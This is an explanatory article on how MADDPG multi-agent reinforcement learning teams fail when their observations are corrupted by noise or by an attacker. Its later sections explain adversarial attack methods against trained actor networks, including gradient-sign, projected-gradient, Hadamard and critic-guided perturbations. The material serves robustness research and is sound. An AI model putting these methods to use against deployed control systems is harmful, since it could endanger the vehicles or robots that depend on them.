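# Robustness of MADDPG agents to corrupted observations

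## How MADDPG trains and runs a team of agents

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) is a reinforcement learning method for training several agents that act in the same environment, as teammates, rivals or a mix of both. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. MADDPG gives each agent two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor turns the agent's own observation into an action. The critic, which is used only to train the actor, estimates the agent's future reward from the observations and actions of all agents. After training, each agent uses only its actor to choose actions.

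MADDPG assumes that observations are accurate. Faulty sensors, random noise or an attacker can corrupt them, and the robustness of MADDPG agents is how well the team still performs its task when that happens.

### The game the agents play

In a task called cooperative navigation, for example, three agents move on a flat map and must cover three landmarks without bumping into one another. The state is the position and velocity of everything on the map. Each agent receives only an observation, which is a list of 18 numbers in the version that the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* documents. Four numbers give the agent's own velocity and position, six give the relative positions of the landmarks, and four give the relative positions of the other two agents. The last four carry messages, which this task doesn't use. The observation is nearly complete, missing only the other agents' velocities.

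An action is a push left, right, up or down, or no push. In the original code, archived in OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*, a push changes an agent's velocity, and three quarters of the old velocity carries over to the next step. One wrong push therefore affects the agent's motion for several steps. An episode lasts 25 steps.

After every step, each agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Here it is the negative of the summed distances from each landmark to its nearest agent, minus 1 for each collision. The 2017 paper doesn't make clear which agents are penalized for a collision. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, checked the released code and found that it first penalizes the colliding agents and then spreads the penalty over the team, so all three agents get the same reward. The Farama version penalizes only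 the colliding agents by default, which makes its reward totals hard to compare with the older ones.

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted, $R_i = \sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$. Lowe and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95, so a reward on the last of 25 steps counts about 29% as much as the same reward on the first.

Such a setting is called a partially observable Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a rule that gives the next state, and, for each agent, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means each agent must act on its own limited view.

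A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its action. MADDPG's actors use deterministic policies, which always give the same action for the same observation, whereas a stochastic policy samples an action from a probability distribution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) also calls the actors "reactive", meaning that they use only the latest observation and keep no memory of earlier ones. Lowe and colleagues note that the method would work with networks that have a memory, but their experiments used networks without one, mostly with two layers of 64 units.

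### One round of training

Training alternates between playing and updating. While playing, each agent computes an action from its own observation and adds random exploration noise: $a_i = \mu_i(o_i) + \mathcal{N}_t$, where $\mu_i$ is the actor. Without the noise, the actor would repeat one action in a given situation, and training would have no data on whether another works better. Because the noise is added only to the action, exploration exposes the actor to imprecise movement but not to imprecise observations.

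MADDPG then stores the whole step in a replay buffer with room for a million entries. An entry holds all observations $x = (o_1, \dots, o_N)$, all actions, all rewards and all next observations $x'$. After every 100 new entries, each agent draws a random batch from the buffer and updates its critic. The critic's estimate $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ should match the return that agent $i$ can expect when the agents take these actions and then follow their policies. Nobody knows that return in advance, so MADDPG builds a target $y$ and shrinks the squared error between the two:

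$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y)^2\big], \qquad y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\big(x', \mu_1'(o_1'), \dots, \mu_N'(o_N')\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward that agent $i$ actually received, $o_j'$ is agent $j$'s next observation, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the batch. $Q_i'$ and $\mu_j'$ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actors. The target is thus one step of real reward plus a discounted guess about everything after it. (The 2017 paper prints the old observations inside the target actors. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, write the formula with the next ones, as here, and the logic of the target requires that.)

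The actor learns from the critic by what is known as the deterministic policy gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\big]$$

$J$ is the expected return and $\theta_i$ is the actor's weights. The factor $\nabla_{a_i} Q_i$ measures how the critic's estimate would change if agent $i$ altered its action slightly while the others kept to their stored actions. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i$ measures how the action would change if the weights did. Their product is the direction in which to move the weights, so reward affects the actor only through the critic's gradient. For example, an agent may be drifting towards a landmark that a teammate already covers, while the free landmark lies to its left. If the critic's estimate rises with a stronger push to the left, the update shifts the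 weights so that the agent pushes harder to the left when it receives this observation.

MADDPG uses the slow copies, or target networks, to compute $y$ because it would otherwise depend directly on the weights being trained. After each update, MADDPG moves the copies slightly towards the current weights: $\theta_i' \leftarrow \tau\theta_i + (1-\tau)\theta_i'$, with τ = 0.01. The share of the old weights therefore halves in about 69 updates. Random sampling from the buffer also helps to stabilize learning. Neither method fully stabilizes it, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stale stored experience and critic overfitting among the factors MADDPG can be sensitive to.

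The actor's formula needs continuous actions, because a choice between "left" and "right" has no gradient. For discrete choices MADDPG uses the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth and partly random stand-in for picking one option. Tilbury and colleagues explain that this stand-in biases the gradient, and with a better estimator they got up to 55% higher returns in some grid-world tasks. More important for robustness, the Gumbel-Softmax makes the policies produce random samples, as *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, so MADDPG's policies are strictly deterministic only when actions are continuous. It is not always clear which form an experiment used. OpenAI's documentation of the standard tasks describes the actions as discrete, while Farama Foundation's *MPE* gives continuous actions as the original default.

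### Why the critic receives everything and then goes

From one agent's point of view, its teammates are part of the environment, and they change as they learn. A push to the left that earned a reward early in training may cause a collision later, because a teammate now goes there too. This non-stationarity makes old experience misleading. A critic that receives every agent's actions avoids much of this problem because, given the state and all the actions, the next state does not depend on the policies that produced those actions.

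Lowe and colleagues give a second reason, which is noise in the learning signal. In their toy game, N agents each choose between two actions at random and get a reward only if all choices match. The chance that an ordinary policy gradient estimate from one sample points the right way falls as $0.5^N$, which is one in eight for three agents. Feeding the other agents' actions to the critic removes a large source of that randomness. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), a referee objected that the paper gives no such figure for MADDPG itself, and that any algorithm would need exponentially many tries to see a success in this game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a centralised critic has no theoretical advantage over a decentralised one for learning to cooperate. The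 benefit to MADDPG is therefore practical, in that a centralised critic's values may be easier to learn.

This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and Amato calls it the most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning. In cooperative navigation with continuous actions, each critic takes 54 observation values and 15 action values as input, while each actor takes 18 observation values. Computing $y$ also requires the other agents' policies, which are easy to obtain in a simulator (Lowe and colleagues offer a variant in which agents learn approximations of them). An agent running on its own doesn't have the other agents' observations, actions or policies, but it doesn't need them, because the critic is used only to update the actor's weights and can be discarded after training.

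### The particle tasks and the 2017 results

Cooperative navigation is one of the particle environments, the small two-dimensional tasks released with MADDPG. Much of the work on corrupted observations uses these environments, including *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022). In that paper, Han, Su and colleagues also test on a task they call exchange target, which closely resembles `simple_reference` in OpenAI's code.

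| Task | Name in the code | Players | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | `simple_spread` | 3 agents, 3 landmarks | Cover every landmark without collisions |
| Physical deception | `simple_adversary` | 2 agents, 1 adversary, 2 landmarks | Get one agent to the target landmark and keep the adversary off it; only the agents observe which landmark is the target |
| Keep-away | `simple_push` | 1 agent, 1 adversary, a target landmark | The agent must reach the target; the adversary pushes it away or occupies the spot |
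| Predator-prey | `simple_tag` | Several slow predators, 1 fast prey, obstacles | Predators gain reward for each collision with the prey, which loses reward |
| Exchange target | resembles `simple_reference` | 2 agents, 3 landmarks | Each agent must reach a landmark that only the other one observes, so they have to exchange messages |

The player counts are for the usual versions of these tasks. An "adversary" here is a rival player with its own actor, and it cannot corrupt any agent's observations.

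In 2017 Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG mainly with DDPG, the single-agent method it extends, with each DDPG agent learning separately. In cooperative navigation with three agents, MADDPG teams had 0.209 collisions per episode against 0.375 for DDPG, and stayed slightly closer to the landmarks. With six agents the gap in collisions was smaller, at 1.366 against 1.585. In physical deception, MADDPG agents reached the target in 92.2% of episodes against a DDPG adversary, which succeeded in 16.4%. With the methods swapped, the DDPG agents succeeded in 68.9% and the MADDPG adversary in 59.0%. The widest gap came in a task where a speaker tells a listener which landmark to visit. The listener reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and 32.0% with DDPG. Lowe and colleagues also trained ensembles of policies to cope with opponents who change their behaviour. All these tests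 used uncorrupted observations. One of the NeurIPS referees found the results less convincing because they came from a single environment.

Researchers still build on MADDPG. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) limits the critic to nearby agents. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) uses MADDPG to train agents that propose and test conjectures. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) builds on it to train connected vehicles that have to cope with false readings.

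### Corrupted observations

MADDPG uses observations in the actor's input, the critic's input and the stored experience. A false number in the actor's input immediately produces a wrong action. In the critic's input, it distorts the value estimate, whose gradient then updates the actor in the wrong direction. A false number in the replay buffer can be sampled repeatedly until newer entries replace it, and if it is in the next observations, it also corrupts the target $y$. After training, only the actor's input remains, because the agents no longer use the critic or the replay buffer.

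When an observation is corrupted, the actor receives $\tilde{o}_i = o_i + \delta_i$ instead of the true observation $o_i$, but the next state and the reward still depend on the true state and the action taken. If a landmark is to an agent's left and the corrupted observation places it to the right, the agent may push right and leave the landmark uncovered. Corruption differs from partial observability, where the agent's view is incomplete but true, and from a compromised teammate, which misleads the other agents through its behavior without altering their sensors.

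Without a limit on the corruption, an attacker could replace the observation altogether. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the most any single number may change: $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. All 18 numbers can shift by that much at once. Whether a budget is small depends on the scale of the task. Agents and landmarks in the particle tasks typically start between −1 and 1 on each axis, about one or two units apart. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift a landmark's apparent position along each axis by up to a twentieth of the starting area's width. Han and colleagues, who write the budget as $d$, set it to 1.0. That is half the width, often enough to make a landmark on the left appear on the right.

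The effect of corrupted observations depends on when the corruption happens. After training, the weights no longer change, so false observations can only make actors that learned from true ones choose bad actions. During training, false observations can also change what the actors learn, for the worse or, if designers add them deliberately, for the better. Experimenters can also choose which inputs to corrupt. Han and colleagues' own algorithm perturbs what the actors receive during training but uses the true state for the critic and the replay buffer.

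Noise and attacks also differ, even under the same budget. Noise does not depend on the policy it disturbs; Han and colleagues sample theirs from a normal distribution truncated at −1 and 1. An attacker chooses the perturbation that will do the most harm, for instance by following a network's gradient or by training a second network to lower the team's return. Han and colleagues show that when observations are perturbed by a fixed rule, including random noise, the problem reduces to ordinary partial observability. This reduction does not cover an attacker who adapts to the agents' policies, because the perturbations then depend on what the agents have learned.

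## Why small input errors change the team's actions and why nothing in MADDPG prevents it

A corrupted observation lowers the team's reward only by changing an agent's actions, so the harm depends first on how sensitive the actor's output is to small changes in its input.

### How an error passes through the actor

For a small error $\delta_i$, a first-order expansion gives the new action:

$$\mu_i(o_i + \delta_i) \approx \mu_i(o_i) + \nabla_{o_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\delta_i$$

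The gradient $\nabla_{o_i}\mu_i$ gives the rate at which the action changes with each input. (An actor with several outputs has one gradient per output.) Under a budget ε, the largest change in an output is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An attacker achieves it by moving every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this attack, the fast gradient sign method, to fool image classifiers.

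"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes networks' sensitivity to small input errors to their nearly linear behaviour. MADDPG's actors fit this description because Lowe and colleagues built them from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Apart from any squashing function at the output, such an actor responds exactly linearly to an input error until the error switches a unit on or off.

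Nothing in MADDPG's training keeps the derivative of the action with respect to the observation small. That derivative doesn't appear in the actor's update, which multiplies the derivative of the action with respect to the weights by the derivative of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. MADDPG also computes the update only at stored observations, and moves the weights to raise the critic's estimate there. Two actors that give the same actions at every stored observation score equally well, even if one of them changes its action abruptly right next to those observations.

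The stored observations are also sparse. In cooperative navigation, 14 of the 18 numbers in an observation vary, and a million points spread evenly over 14 dimensions come to fewer than three per axis. Even new, uncorrupted observations fall between the stored ones, and the network interpolates well enough on average in the situations that normally occur. But an attacker can search for nearby observations where it interpolates badly.

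PaddlePaddle's open-source implementation, *Source code for parl.algorithms.paddle.maddpg* (2022), adds a term to the actor's loss. The loss is the negative of the critic's estimate plus 0.001 times the mean square of the network's raw outputs. The added term discourages large outputs rather than outputs that change quickly with the observation. It is smallest where the output crosses zero, which can be where the slope is steepest. The code also clips the gradient of each update to a norm of 0.5, but this only limits how far the weights move in one update, and many small updates can still produce a steep actor.

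Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argue that a deep classifier can represent a function that resists perturbations, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes later reinforcement learning research that adds this requirement by keeping the policy consistent under perturbation. One reason to expect this to help is that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, that for a single agent the change in the action distribution bounds the loss of value.

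### An agent that turns round

An agent might be on a line between two landmarks, with landmark 1 at distance $d_1$ to its right and landmark 2 at distance $d_2$ to its left. Its actor outputs $\tanh(10(d_2 - d_1))$, where 1 is a full push to the right and −1 a full push to the left, so the agent heads for the nearer landmark. With $d_1 = 0.50$ and $d_2 = 0.55$, the output is about 0.46, a moderate push to the right.

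An attacker with a budget of 0.1 makes landmark 1 appear at 0.60 and landmark 2 at 0.45. The output becomes $\tanh(-1.5)$, or about −0.91, so the agent now pushes in the wrong direction, about twice as hard as before.

The first-order expansion gives roughly the right size for the change in output. At the true observation, the output changes at a rate of about 7.9 per unit of either distance, so shifting both by 0.1 should lower it by about 1.6. The actual drop is 1.4, because tanh flattens out near −1.

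The steepness of an actor with a factor of 10 is useful on true observations, though it may look like a sign of bad training. With a factor of 1, the output would be 0.05, and the agent would hardly move while a landmark half a unit away stayed empty. Training can also produce this steepness by itself. Suppose the critic's estimate rises with a stronger push to the right whenever landmark 1 is slightly nearer, and with a stronger push to the left whenever landmark 2 is slightly nearer. Updates then move the actor's outputs for these similar observations in opposite directions. To output 0.9 when $d_2 - d_1$ is 0.05 and −0.9 when it is −0.05, an actor needs a slope of at least 18 somewhere in between.

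The false observation also looks ordinary. Both landmarks appear 0.1 further to the right than they are, as they would from a spot 0.1 further to the left. If the attacker shifts the agent's own position and its readings of its teammates to match, the observation is consistent, and the push to the left would be correct for an agent at that other spot. A sudden jump in the landmarks' apparent positions could still reveal the attack, since landmarks don't move and the agent's velocity wouldn't explain the change. But the standard MADDPG actor can't detect the jump because it has no memory of the previous step.

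A lone agent loses little reward from this mistake, because landmark 2 is only 0.05 further away than landmark 1. Small mistakes often do little harm, because a well-trained actor's output should lie close to the maximum of its critic's estimate. When that maximum is smooth, the loss grows with the square of the change in the action, so halving the change quarters the loss. The mistake does more harm when it is repeated. An attacker who reverses the shift each time the agent crosses the midpoint can keep turning it back, so that it covers neither landmark, provided momentum doesn't carry it more than 0.1 from the midpoint. The mistake also does more harm when a teammate is already on its way to landmark 2.

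### Why noise tests understate attacks

A second example shows how much the direction of an error matters. Suppose an actor's output, before any squashing, is simply the sum of its 18 inputs, and the budget is again 0.1. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the shift in the sum has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{18}$, or about 0.42. An attacker who moves every input by 0.1 in the same direction shifts the sum by $0.1 \times 18 = 1.8$, more than four times as much.

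Random signs match the attacker's choice once in 262,144 draws, and only about 1.5% of draws push the sum at least half as far in the harmful direction. Noise that changes independently at every step also cancels over time. Over a 25-step episode, the average random shift has a standard deviation of about 0.08, while the attacker can produce a shift of 1.8 at each step. Because an agent's velocity carries over from step to step, its motion partly averages out the noise.

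Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on random noise helps a network resist attacks. Their network for recognizing handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on images perturbed by the attack cut the error rate to 17.9%. They argue that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction, so it rarely gives the network a harder example to learn from.

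Image results exaggerate the gap between worst-case and random errors for MADDPG agents, though. With equal weights, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$ and the typical random shift in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so their ratio is $\sqrt{n}$. That is 28 for a digit image of 784 pixels. In cooperative navigation, an agent observes six numbers for each agent in the task, so the ratio is 4.2 with three agents (18 inputs) and 6 with six agents. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found experimentally that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows. They did not settle whether the main cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

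Unequal weights further narrow the gap between random and worst-case errors. Only two inputs affected the action of the agent between the landmarks, so random signs would have produced the worst combination a quarter of the time. A noise test is therefore fairly informative when an actor relies on a few inputs.

Some of the actor's 18 inputs may also affect its actions even though they carry no information. In the Farama Foundation's code for cooperative navigation, the four unused message inputs are always zero. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on these four inputs keep their random starting values unless a designer adds a term that shrinks them. The actor works normally while the messages stay at zero, but an attacker who can alter them can change its actions through these untrained weights.

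Passing a noise test is good evidence that a team can cope with many small, independent sensor errors, but weak evidence that it can cope with an attacker or an ordinary fault that pushes many readings the same way. A miscalibrated position sensor can shift every landmark's observed position in the same direction, as the attacker did in the first example. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and crashes into a wall.

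### From one wrong action to a failed team

In cooperative navigation, when two agents go to the same landmark, another is left empty. Han and colleagues open with an example of this. The agents pick different landmarks when their observations are true, but with perturbed observations they head the wrong way and leave one uncovered. The reward counts only the agent nearest to each landmark, so the second agent to arrive adds almost nothing. If the empty landmark is one unit from its nearest agent, it lowers the team's reward by 1 at every step, or by up to 25 over an episode.

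Two agents that occupy the same landmark also always collide. In the Farama Foundation's code, an agent occupies a landmark when its centre is within 0.1 of it, so the centres of two agents on one landmark are at most 0.2 apart. Agents collide when their centres are less than 0.3 apart.

Agents have momentum and keep three quarters of their velocity from one step to the next, so a single wrong push eventually moves an agent four times as far as it does in the first step, unless the agent corrects it. The error also affects the rest of the team, because teammates respond to the misplaced agent even when their own observations are accurate.

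Errors in several agents can do more harm together than separately. If two agents should pass each other 0.5 apart and one drifts 0.12 towards the other, the gap is 0.38 and they don't collide. If both drift, the gap is 0.26 and they do. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this non-separable safety coupling. They studied algorithms that maximize reward while keeping a safety cost below a threshold, which MADDPG doesn't do, and derived an upper bound on how much false observations can raise that cost. The bound grows with the square of the number of agents whose observations the attacker controls, and in proportion to the perturbation budget. Doubling the number of attacked agents can therefore do more harm than doubling the size of the errors, although the actual harm may grow more slowly than the bound.

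For the same reason, experimenters need to report how they distribute noise across a team. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates small noise on all agents from larger noise on a single agent.

Teammates with true observations can also repair some of the damage. If agents 1 and 2 are both at landmark 2, agent 2 could leave for the empty landmark. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a team is at its safety limit and the unaffected agents' actions influence the cost, those agents always have a response that cancels a small cost increase to first order. Trained agents may still fail to choose that response.

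MADDPG agents have some preparation for such situations, because all agents make many mistakes early in training and the replay buffer keeps those steps for a long time. Lowe and colleagues trained on the speaker and listener task for 25,000 episodes of 25 steps each. That makes 625,000 entries, too few to fill a buffer of a million, so the first episodes would have stayed in it until training ended.

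During training, MADDPG agents don't encounter a teammate that keeps making the same mistake because its observations keep misleading it. The critic's target uses the actions that slowly updated copies of the actors choose at the true next observations. In effect, the critic values every action as if all agents will act on correct information from the next step onwards, so an action that is safe only when teammates observe correctly gets full credit. For example, if agent 1 usually gives way when two agents meet at a landmark, staying put gets a high value for agent 2. Agent 2 then still stays put when a false observation keeps agent 1 from giving way.

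False observations can stop a team from finishing its task rather than merely slow it down. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) gives an example using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method with stochastic policies, rather than MADDPG. In one episode under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.20, the ordinary team moved erratically and reached one of four goals. A team trained against such attacks reached all four from the same starting positions. One episode does not show how often teams fail like this.

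### When the corruption happens during training

So far the weights were fixed and the actors had learned from true observations. If the sensors are faulty during training, each entry in the replay buffer combines false observations with a reward that comes from the true state. The recorded action is the one the agent took, but the actor computed it from a false observation.

The critic then learns to connect true rewards with wrong observations. Random errors weaken the relationship it learns, just as noise in the input flattens the slope of a straight-line fit. For a position spread evenly between −1 and 1, noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 flattens the slope by about 1%, but noise between −1 and 1 halves it. A critic is not linear, and it receives several agents' readings of the same landmarks, which can offset some of the noise. The effect still matters for the actor because the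 best direction to push depends on where the landmarks are. If the critic responds too weakly to their positions, its gradient gives the actor too little information about which way to push.

False next observations corrupt the target as well. Suppose the reward is −1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the critic's slow copy would give the true next situation a value of −10. The target is then −10.5. If the false next observation raises the next situation's value to −8, the target becomes −8.6. The critic's estimate moves towards this target, its slow copy follows, and the error enters the targets for earlier steps. When false readings raise the value of every next situation by the same amount $e$, the critic's estimates can end up too high by $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, or $19e$, in a long enough task. Because the actor uses only the critic's gradient, an error that is the same for every action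 does not mislead it, but the actor learns the wrong behaviour when the error makes one action look better than another.

Each agent also draws a false entry from a full replay buffer about ten times on average before newer data replace it, given the batches of 1,024 that Lowe and colleagues used.

Training on imperfect observations can help if the agents will have the same sensor noise later, because they can learn to allow for it, for example by keeping further apart. An actor that uses only the latest reading can't do this very well, because it needs a memory of earlier readings to average out some of the noise.

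Han and colleagues trained MADDPG agents on perturbed observations. Over the last 1,000 training episodes of cooperative navigation, the mean reward was −506 with random noise and −549 with a trained adversary. Ordinary MADDPG agents scored −389 in tests with true observations. The ranking was the same in exchange target and keep-away. Because the perturbations were still present when the rewards were measured, these figures don't show how much of the loss came from what the agents had learned and how much from acting on corrupted observations. Testing the same agents on true observations would separate the two. Part of the gap between noise and adversary may also come from the size of the perturbations, because the random noise often fell well inside its limits, while the adversary could use the full range allowed.

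Zhang and colleagues report that, for most of their single-agent tasks, adding adversarial observations to the replay buffer without further changes either made training unstable and performance worse or did little to improve robustness against strong attacks. An attacker can also corrupt the training data, which Zhu and colleagues list as a separate kind of attack on multi-agent learning. Such an attacker doesn't need access to the agents' sensors after training, because the corrupted data has already affected the agents' weights.

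### Parts of MADDPG that might look like defences

MADDPG adds exploration noise to actions, so the actor always receives a true observation. The noise offers some indirect protection, because false observations do harm by causing wrong actions, and exploration gives the agents frequent experience of the effects of wrong actions. But after noise alters its action, an agent receives its true position at the next step and can correct the error, whereas an agent with a faulty sensor may receive another false position and repeat the mistake. The noise is normally absent once training ends, as *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) explains for single-agent DDPG.

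**Target networks** are slowly updated copies that make the learning targets change more smoothly during training. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) gives this as the reason they stabilize DDPG. But smoothing the targets over time doesn't smooth the actor's response to observations. If small observation changes cause large changes in the actor's output, the same will be true of its target copy once it catches up. Because each update moves the target networks only slightly, they reduce the effect of one bad batch, but they only delay the effect of lasting corruption.

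The centralised critic receives every agent's observations, which is enough information to detect some false readings. For example, agent 1's reading of agent 2's relative position should be the exact negative of agent 2's reading of agent 1's. But the two always agree when training uses true observations, so the critic is never trained on a disagreement. It also outputs only an estimate of future reward, so it has no way to flag a false reading. The critic is not used after training, and no other part of MADDPG compares the agents' observations.

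In one variant of MADDPG, each agent learns approximations of the other agents' policies from their stored observations and actions, and uses them to compute the critic's target. When Lowe and colleagues tried this in the speaker and listener task, the agents succeeded as often as with the real policies, even though the speaker's model of the listener remained fairly inaccurate. MADDPG doesn't use these models to detect faults, although in principle they could help, because a teammate whose movements no longer match the model may have a bad sensor. Detection would be difficult because the model needs the teammate's observation as input, which an agent on its own doesn't have. If the agent did receive that observation and it was false, an accurate model would predict the same wrong action that the teammate takes, so the agent would see no mismatch.

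**Policy ensembles.** This is the part of the 2017 paper that deals explicitly with robustness, by which Lowe and colleagues mean robustness to other agents who change their strategy. Each agent has several sub-policies, each with its own replay buffer, and MADDPG picks one at random for each episode. An opponent then can't succeed by adapting to a single way of playing. Lowe and colleagues used three sub-policies in two of the tasks and two in predator-prey, and ran 1,000 trials of each pairing:

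| Task and measure | Both sides single | Ensemble agents, single adversary | Single agents, ensemble adversary | Both sides ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away: frames in which the adversary occupies the goal | 7.94 | 7.74 | 8.35 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception: frames in which the adversary stays at the goal | 4.25 | 4.10 | 5.55 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey: collisions with the prey, which is the adversary here | 0.201 | 0.211 | 0.125 | 0.17 |

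Agents do better when the first two numbers are low and the third is high. (The paper's text calls the second task cooperative navigation, but the results are for physical deception, which has an adversary while cooperative navigation does not.) Against a single-policy adversary, an ensemble improved the agents' results by only 2.5% to 5%. Adversaries gained more from using an ensemble. In physical deception, an ensemble adversary spent 31% more time at the goal, and in predator-prey, an ensemble prey suffered 38% fewer collisions. The paper gives no error margins for these averages, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

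All these tests used true observations, and the design gives little reason to expect protection against false ones. Only one sub-policy acts in each episode, so the others cannot outvote it if it is misled. Every sub-policy also learned from true observations, and a small input change can alter its actions as sharply as those of a single policy. Even combining networks gives little protection against attacks, at least in image recognition. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve digit classifiers, the error rate was 91.1% under an attack on the whole ensemble and 87.9% under an attack on only one member.

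An ensemble might still help a misled agent's teammates by getting them used to partners who behave in different ways. But in the 2017 experiments, Lowe and colleagues had all cooperating agents use the same policy within an episode to speed up learning, so the agents met varied behavior mostly in their opponents.

Lowe and colleagues wanted agents that learn to coordinate and then act on local information alone, and they tested them in a simulator with exact observations, so it would be unfair to call these gaps defects of the original method. Han and colleagues point out that the other multi-agent methods they reviewed also assume true states during training. The criticism applies to anyone who gives the trained actors real sensors without adding protection. Adding a term to the training is not hard in itself. PaddlePaddle's actor loss already combines the critic's estimate with a penalty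 on large outputs, and a penalty on outputs that change too quickly could go in the same line of code.

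## How observations are manipulated and what MADDPG teams then do wrong

An attacker who can alter an agent's observations still has to find an alteration that hurts the team. Some attackers know nothing about the team, some can read its observations and actions, and some have the trained networks. Researchers have built attacks for each of these cases, but often tested them on algorithms other than MADDPG, most commonly QMIX and MAPPO. In QMIX, each agent estimates the value of each of its discrete actions, and a mixing network combines these estimates into a value for the team. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO and has stochastic policies.

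### Attacks without any knowledge of the team

Random noise has no objective and requires only the ability to change the agents' sensor readings. Han and colleagues used truncated normal noise with an uncertainty level of 0.5. If 0.5 is the standard deviation, a reading moves by about 0.36 on average, out of a budget of 1.0.

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) compare several kinds of noise. One shifts every reading up or down at random by exactly ε, the maximum allowed. Another drifts slowly, so its errors don't cancel from step to step as independent errors do.

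Their Hadamard attack doesn't read anything either, but it makes the agents' errors differ. Suppose two agents receive the coordinates of an object they have to catch. If the attacker shifts the object's apparent position north for one agent and east for the other, they head for different places. To do the same with many readings, the attack uses a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. Each agent's error is a different row multiplied by ε, so for any two agents, half of the altered readings shift in the same direction and half in opposite directions. The number of altered readings has to be a power of two, so in cooperative navigation the attack would shift 16 of the 18 inputs.

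Against MAPPO teams, the Hadamard attack lowered returns more than the most damaging random noise did when agents collected food on a grid or fetched shelves in a warehouse. In several StarCraft battles, it was hardly more effective than noise. Andam and colleagues didn't attack MADDPG, but their results suggest that testing with random noise can underestimate the damage even an attacker with no knowledge could do.

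### Attacks that follow a network's gradient

An attacker who has a copy of the actor can search for the observation that changes its action most:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\mu_i(o_i+\delta_i) - \mu_i(o_i)\big\|^2$$

The gradient of this objective is zero at $\delta_i = 0$, where the two actions are equal, so the search must start from a random perturbation. It then takes small steps along the sign of the gradient, clipping the perturbation to the budget after each one. This procedure, projected gradient descent, is an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method. It usually finds more damaging perturbations than a single step does because an actor responds linearly only to small changes in its observation.

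However, a large change in the action is not always harmful. Suppose an agent is pushing gently to the right, at 0.2, towards the landmark it should cover. Within the budget, the attacker can raise this to 1 or reverse it to −0.5. The attacker chooses 1 because that is the larger change, and the agent reaches its landmark sooner. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar weakness when they attacked one agent in a QMIX team, where the plain fast gradient sign method did less damage than making the agent act at random.

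An attacker who also has the critic can look for harmful actions instead:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} Q_i\big(x, a_1, \dots, \mu_i(o_i+\delta_i), \dots, a_N\big)$$

The critic still receives the true $x$, so the attack affects its estimate only through the action. By the chain rule, the attacker needs two derivatives: how the critic's estimate changes with the action, and how the action changes with the observation. MADDPG uses the first derivative to adjust the actor's weights so that the estimate rises, while the attacker uses it to adjust the observation so that the estimate falls.

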